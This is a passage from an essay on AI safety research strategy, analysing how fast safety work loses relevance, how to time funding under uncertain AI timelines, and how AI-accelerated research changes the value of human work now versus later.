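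Judging by how the research works, much the same should be true of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A map of one network's internal workings describes only that network, but the tools that produced it may work on any model with a similar design. A change of design could make both the map and the tools useless.

There is also little evidence that theory lasts longer. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* suggests that papers which gather citations slowly and steadily are often theoretical or foundational, but presents this as speculation. Theory can depend on assumptions about AI systems that turn out to be wrong, in which case it may never have been useful.

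Trained people may be the most durable product of research, because they can learn new methods. The language researchers who changed direction after ChatGPT are an encouraging example, though the interviews don't show how much of their earlier skill remained useful.

If some kinds of work last much longer than others, a field has no single depreciation rate. Suppose half of its research loses value at 30 per cent a year and the other half at 3 per cent. The table shows how much of today's stock survives and the constant rate that would produce the same loss.

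| Years from now | Left of the short-lived half | Left of the long-lived half | Left in total | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 97% | 86% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 22% | 86% | 54% | 12.3% |
| 10 | 5% | 74% | 40% | 9.3% |
| 28 | 0.02% | 43% | 22% | 5.5% |

The rate falls over time because the short-lived work disappears first. This may partly explain why Australian inventions lost value quickly for two years and slowly after that. A rate measured over a short period can therefore be badly wrong over a long one. This field lost 14 per cent of its stock in a year. At that constant rate, about 1 per cent would be left after 28 years, but the true figure is 22 per cent.

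## When to do AI safety work that may lose its relevance

It makes sense to do work that lasts for decades before work that lasts only a few years. The philosopher Toby Ord argued for roughly this order in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on reducing existential risks, which are disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

Ord's reason for delay is that people are bad at predicting which work will be useful years later. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that a different kind is more dangerous, that a change in policy would have done more good, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

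Other work gains from an early start. One kind is what Ord calls course setting, since the sooner people find out that they are working on the wrong problem, the less effort they waste. Lasting improvements in skills and organisations bring benefits for longer if they come early, and so does growth, such as raising money or recruiting. Some research also has serial depth, where each stage has to wait for the one before, so adding people later can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this reason, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

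The essay doesn't state a depreciation rate, but it implies one of 6.6 to 9.2 per cent a year, the constant rate at which work would lose nine-tenths of its value over 25 to 35 years. Ord takes most of the risk to be that far away, and cites a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading researchers. The implied rate is close to the roughly 10 per cent that follows from Cook and Corlouer's corrected guess about language-model research. But besides lost relevance, Ord's factor of ten also covers work that others would have done anyway and work that later tools would make easier.

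Ord also thought that an hour of recruiting could easily produce a hundred hours of later work. That takes growth of 13 to 18 per cent a year for the whole 25 to 35 years, which is a lot to expect of any movement. Ord himself expected growth to level off once the most interested people had joined.

The expert forecasts in that essay are now old. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. The median date has hardly moved since 2014, but it is now only 12 years away. At the rates implied by the earlier essay, specific research done today would keep between a third and a half of its value until 2038, and about four-fifths if such AI arrived in three years. Nearsightedness is therefore a much weaker reason to wait than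 it was.

Ord points out that if AI comes late, plans tailored to today's world are less likely to work, because the leading companies, governments and core technologies may be different by 2035. He recommends also doing projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

### AI soon or AI later

Cotton-Barratt turned this kind of choice into a calculation in 2015. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at AI arriving "later", in the 50 years after that. Under logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work aimed at either case is worth

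p n / r

where p is the probability of that case and n/r, as before, is the relevance of work done now divided by the relevance-weighted total at the deadline. With a constant depreciation rate, n/r is e^(−δτ)/S(T), so p is the only new term.

Colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates.

| Ratio | Range of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17–1.7 | 0.22 |
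| Relevance of work done now, soon to later | 0.5–3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4–30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 1–10 | 3 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work aimed at early AI is about three times as valuable as one aimed at later AI. This assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the opposite extreme, in which work today leads to more work later and the total grows exponentially. An extra unit then matters in proportion to how much it adds to past work. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so a unit aimed at later AI is about 1.5 times as valuable as one aimed at early AI.

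Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere in between. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better than the other, and he weakly favoured more work on early AI. The estimates are too uncertain to support a much stronger conclusion. In the first model, taking the lowest estimate for every ratio gives 0.12, and taking the highest gives 153.

A constant depreciation rate makes the estimates easier to check, because it links the second and third ratios. If AI comes either 10 or 45 years after 2015, the midpoints of the two periods, a relevance ratio of 1.5 implies that δ is only 1.2 per cent a year. Even the highest estimate, 3, implies 3.1 per cent, well below the rate implied by Ord's factor of ten. The table shows the first model's results at different rates, assuming that effort started from nothing in 2015 and grew by 5 per cent a year.

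| Depreciation rate | Relevance ratio | Ratio of total work | Value of soon-focused work relative to later-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 2.9 |
| 1.2% | 1.5 | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| 3% | 2.9 | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 33 | 7.4 | 54 |

Anyone who accepted Ord's view of nearsightedness should therefore have strongly favoured early AI for any direct research, even though early AI seemed unlikely. Depreciation affects the second model much less. A stock that is 1 per cent larger can remain 1 per cent larger as it grows, and the only change is that the fourth ratio uses the surviving stock instead of all past work.

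The probabilities have changed more than anything else since 2015. In Ord's 2026 forecast, the chance of AI within 20 years is more than 50 per cent. The chance for the following 50 years is below 40 per cent, because a tenth of the probability lies more than a century away. The ratio of the first chance to the second is therefore above 1.25, compared with a median estimate of 0.22 in 2015. If the other medians still held, work aimed at early AI would be at least 19 times as valuable in the first model and almost 4 times in the second.

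But the median for past work probably no longer holds. Ord now sees many more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, and suspects that people already working on AI risk may be focusing too much on short timelines. If the surviving work aimed at early AI is now a few times larger than the work aimed at later AI, the second model could again favour work aimed at later AI.

### How fast to spend the money

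Cook and Corlouer (2022) asked how much of their capital funders should spend each year. In their model, the stock of research R follows

dR/dt = x^η R^α + λR

where x is yearly spending on research, η is again the exponent for diminishing returns within a year, and α sets whether existing research makes new research cheaper or more expensive. A negative λ means that research goes out of date. Their best guesses are 0.3 for η, zero for α and −0.03 for λ, so this is the rule dS/dt = I^η − δS with the 3 per cent guess for δ.

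The rest of the model does not use logarithmic returns. Funders also build a stock of influence over AI developers, and the two stocks together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra work helps little when the world is badly unprepared, a great deal when it is moderately prepared, and little again once success is nearly certain.

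A computer searched for the spending schedule that gave the highest chance of success. These are the average shares of capital to spend each year between 2022 and 2030, for different median dates of AI's arrival. (The ranges in the bottom row are there because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places.)

| Difficulty of making AI safe | AI around 2030 | AI around 2040 | AI around 2050 |
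|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending 3 per cent at most. Compared with spending 4 per cent a year for ever, the best schedule raised the model's measure of success by 39 per cent in the medium case with AI around 2030, but by less than 2 per cent in the hard case with AI around 2050. When they drew the inputs at random to reflect their uncertainty, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent.

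The S-shaped curve explains why difficulty raises spending in the first column and lowers it in the others. If the problem is hard and AI is near, only very fast spending can reach the steep part of the curve in time. If AI is decades away, funders do better to let their money grow first.

Depreciation is a reason to spend later if the deadline is known. Effort should then grow by δ/(1 − η) a year, or by (r + δ)/(1 − η) if unspent money earns a return r. Cook and Corlouer expect r to settle at 8.5 per cent, in which case spending should grow by 16 per cent a year if δ is 3 per cent and by 26 per cent if δ is 10 per cent. With 20 years to go, only 16 per cent of all spending would fall in the first decade at the lower δ, and 7 per cent at the higher. The main reason to spend sooner is that nobody knows the deadline, and money still unspent when AI arrives may have achieved nothing.

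Some of the model's inputs went out of date almost immediately. Cook and Corlouer put the effective altruism community's capital at $32.3 billion, including the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That figure dated from October 2022, and FTX collapsed the next month. The model is sensitive to the amount of capital, because funders with less money should save for longer before trying to reach the steep part of the curve.

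Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research paid for by anyone else, such as universities. They argue that the omission is harmless if there is little such research, and that the funders' own schedule hardly matters if there is a lot. Logarithmic returns suggest that the faster other people's research grows, the stronger the case for spending on early deadlines now and leaving the late ones to others.

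The economist Philip Trammell thought the model was a good starting point but that its mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable. One mistake is in how it treats money spent after a warning that AI is about to arrive. Cook and Corlouer expect poor returns to research in that period, so they lower the exponent η from 0.3 to 0.05, but the effect depends on the unit of money. If $100 million of spending is measured in millions, 100^0.05 is about a third of 100^0.3, so the change makes late spending less productive, as intended. If it is measured in billions, 0.1^0.05 is almost twice 0.1^0.3, so the same change makes late spending more productive.

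The reply was that the main results assume no spending after a warning, and that the other results measure spending in millions of dollars, a unit in which the change works in the right direction. This defends the main table, but not the estimate that a six-month warning would raise the measure of success by 36 per cent, because that number depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. A better method, also proposed in the reply, is to keep the same exponent and multiply the returns by a constant.

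Trammell's more basic objection is that the model treats all funders as one, which makes spending an optimisation problem. A donor who controls only part of the money is in a strategic game, because the right choice depends on what other donors do and how they will respond. Suppose the best joint plan is to spend $100 million this year out of $1 billion. If a large funder with $900 million is already spending $180 million, a small funder with the other $100 million should save all of it. Under the single-funder model, each would spend 10 per cent.

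The reply was that people who fund work on AI risk mostly share a goal, so treating them as one funder is good enough. But a shared goal isn't enough, since the two funders in the example could want exactly the same thing and disagree only about timing.

### How much past safety work survives

Cook and Corlouer also roughly estimate past spending on AI safety research. They assume that it began in 2005 and grew by 25 per cent a year, and they put the total by 2022 at $198 million. For this total, they guessed how much of one large funder's grants went to research and assumed that this funder accounted for two-thirds of all spending.

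If spending had continued to grow at the same rate, it would have reached about $137 million a year in 2026, and the total would be about $543 million. The table shows how much of that total would remain at different depreciation rates. The last column shows the result if spending then stayed at $137 million a year until 2036.

| Depreciation rate | Surviving stock in 2026 | C/S in 2026 | C/S in 2036 without growth |
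|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $486 million | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 10% | $390 million | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 15% | $341 million | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 30% | $248 million | 2.2 | 4.3 |

The dollar figures are uncertain, but the ratios depend only on how long the field has existed and how fast it has grown. At 10 per cent depreciation, C/S would be 1.8 if growth had been 10 per cent a year and about 1.25 if it had been 40 per cent. Counting all past effort without depreciation therefore makes AI safety look somewhat more crowded than it is, but not by enough to change many decisions.

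However, new work still depreciates at the full rate. At 25 per cent growth and 10 per cent depreciation, someone who ignores depreciation overvalues a one-off piece of work if the deadline is more than about three and a half years away.

### When research gets cheaper

Old work can also count for less because new work has become easier to do. Suppose that a researcher-year produces A units of useful work, and that A grows at a rate c as tools improve. The stock of useful work then follows dS/dt = AI − δS. To judge how crowded the field is for a newcomer, we need to know how long it would take to redo the surviving work today. That is Z = S/A researcher-years, and it follows

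dZ/dt = I − (δ + c) Z

This is the usual rule with c added to the depreciation rate. The formula for an extra unit before a deadline changes in the same way, to a e^(−(δ+c)τ)/Z(T). (This derivation is new here, but it follows directly from the definitions.)

In the running example, the surviving stock after 20 years is 633 researcher-years. If AI suddenly doubled everybody's productivity, a team could redo all of it in 317 researcher-years, and an extra researcher-year for immediate use would be worth 3.2 thousandths of *a*, up from 1.6. The field would lose no progress, because the old papers would be as useful as before, so faster research resembles depreciation only when we compare old effort with new effort.

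The best evidence of how much easier research is getting comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

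Outsiders can check only part of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public part relies heavily on test scores, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Ord objects that one model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in scores, and that the speed-up is otherwise about 1.4 times. As Rodriguez notes, METR based its conclusion mainly on the redacted evidence, so the objection weakens the public case more than it weakens the conclusion.

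Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Those using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Such self-reports may well be exaggerated, but even if the figure is accurate, research as a whole would go only twice as fast if about 45 per cent of the work, by time, had not sped up. Kwa similarly argues that eight times as much finished code need not mean eight times as much research, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

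The speed-up for safety research could be smaller or larger than the one METR measured. Suppose AI makes safety researchers k times as productive within the next four years. For any deadline after those four years, a researcher-year at the end of them is worth k e^(4δ) times as much as one today.

| Speed-up k | Source of the figure | Late work relative to early, δ = 3% | Late work relative to early, δ = 10% |
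|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Ord's reading of the test scores | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 | METR's best guess | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | METR's higher figure | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 12 | Staff's self-reports | 13.5 | 17.9 |

If METR's best guess is right, faster research is a stronger reason to wait than depreciation, even if research depreciates by 10 per cent a year. Cook and Corlouer mentioned in 2022 that AI might speed up safety research, but didn't expect leaving this out to affect their results much. The speed-up is now probably the most important omission from their model.

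The speed-up may also continue. If logarithmic returns hold for AI capabilities, a single doubling of productivity raises the pace of progress only temporarily, because the stock soon grows to match. To keep the pace at twice its old level, productivity has to keep rising as fast as research input was growing. If input had been growing at 25 per cent a year, c would also be 25 per cent. Adding 10 per cent depreciation gives 35 per cent a year, and the effort needed to redo today's safety research would halve every two years.

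Faster AI progress also brings the deadline closer, which is a reason to act now. Suppose progress doubles in pace, so that AI arrives in 6 years instead of 12. At 10 per cent depreciation a year, 55 per cent of today's work would survive until then, up from 30 per cent. But if safety work goes out of date because AI systems change, the depreciation rate δ would double too, and the surviving share would still be 30 per cent. Extra work would still be more valuable than at the old pace, because a field of 100 people would have time for only 600 more researcher-years before the deadline instead of 1,200.

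### Leaving the work to later AI systems

Some people conclude that humans should leave most safety research to near-future AI systems. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) describes two ways to think about this. In the additive model, solving the problem takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge what AI systems produce, so the value of the AI research depends on how well those people understand the problem.

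With logarithmic returns, the two models give very different results. Suppose that the deadline in the running example is five years away and that AI systems do the equivalent of 10,000 researcher-years of work shortly before it. In the additive model, the total stock is then 10,651, and a human researcher-year today is worth 0.04 thousandths of *a*. Without the AI research, it would be worth 0.73 thousandths of *a*, about 16 times as much.

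In the multiplicative model, progress depends on the product of human understanding H and AI research M:

V = a log(H × M) = a log H + a log M

An extra unit of human work is now worth 0.73 thousandths of *a* however much research the AI systems do. The essay suggests that each unit of human understanding built now could be worth ten times as much later. It may lead to ten times as much research, but diminishing returns cancel the extra progress.

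People still seem to be needed for judgement. In November 2026 METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check the choice of a research direction. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), adds that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests, and that the gap is growing.

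Skill in supervising AI researchers could itself become obsolete within a few years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the AI capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that, on METR's original plot, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months.

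Even so, someone who expects the additive model to be right should give some weight to the chance that it is wrong. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that human judgement will still be the bottleneck at the deadline. A researcher-year spent today on understanding the problem is then worth 0.11 thousandths of *a* on average, two and a half times its value if the additive model were certain. Nearly two-thirds of that value comes from the case where human judgement is still the bottleneck.

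People's current projects may still not be the best ones to work on. One commenter on the essay argued that learning to supervise research on a particular problem will matter less than being able to use powerful AI systems without causing a catastrophe. Methods for monitoring and checking AI systems would help with every research problem. The commenter would also work now on problems that AI will be slow to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual questions, and on problems that people could get ready for AI to finish with a few years of effort.

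The essay's author replied that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe scientifically, so nobody can show that a new monitoring method makes a more powerful system as safe as an older one. The commenter answered that it is enough for a company's safety team to be equally worried about both systems. Companies do have to make such decisions without exact probabilities. But a method can make a team less worried without making the system safer, and checking for this takes some of the basic understanding that the author wanted people to build.

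A larger AI workforce also makes checking more valuable. If people can trust only a tenth of what AI systems produce, better checks that raise the share to a fifth would double the usable research. With 10,000 researcher-years of AI work, that adds 1,000 usable researcher-years, as much as the whole field in the running example produces in ten years. Extra human research on the problems themselves could not realistically add that much in the last year before a deadline.

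A funder who waits also needs to know when to stop. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company reported that it was still below this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it. In November Anthropic said that it had crossed the threshold, partly based on what it expected from its next models. A funder waiting for that announcement might have heard almost four months late. The same delay before the arrival of general AI would use up more than half of the six months' warning in Cook and Corlouer's model, and training people to check AI research could easily take longer than the time left.
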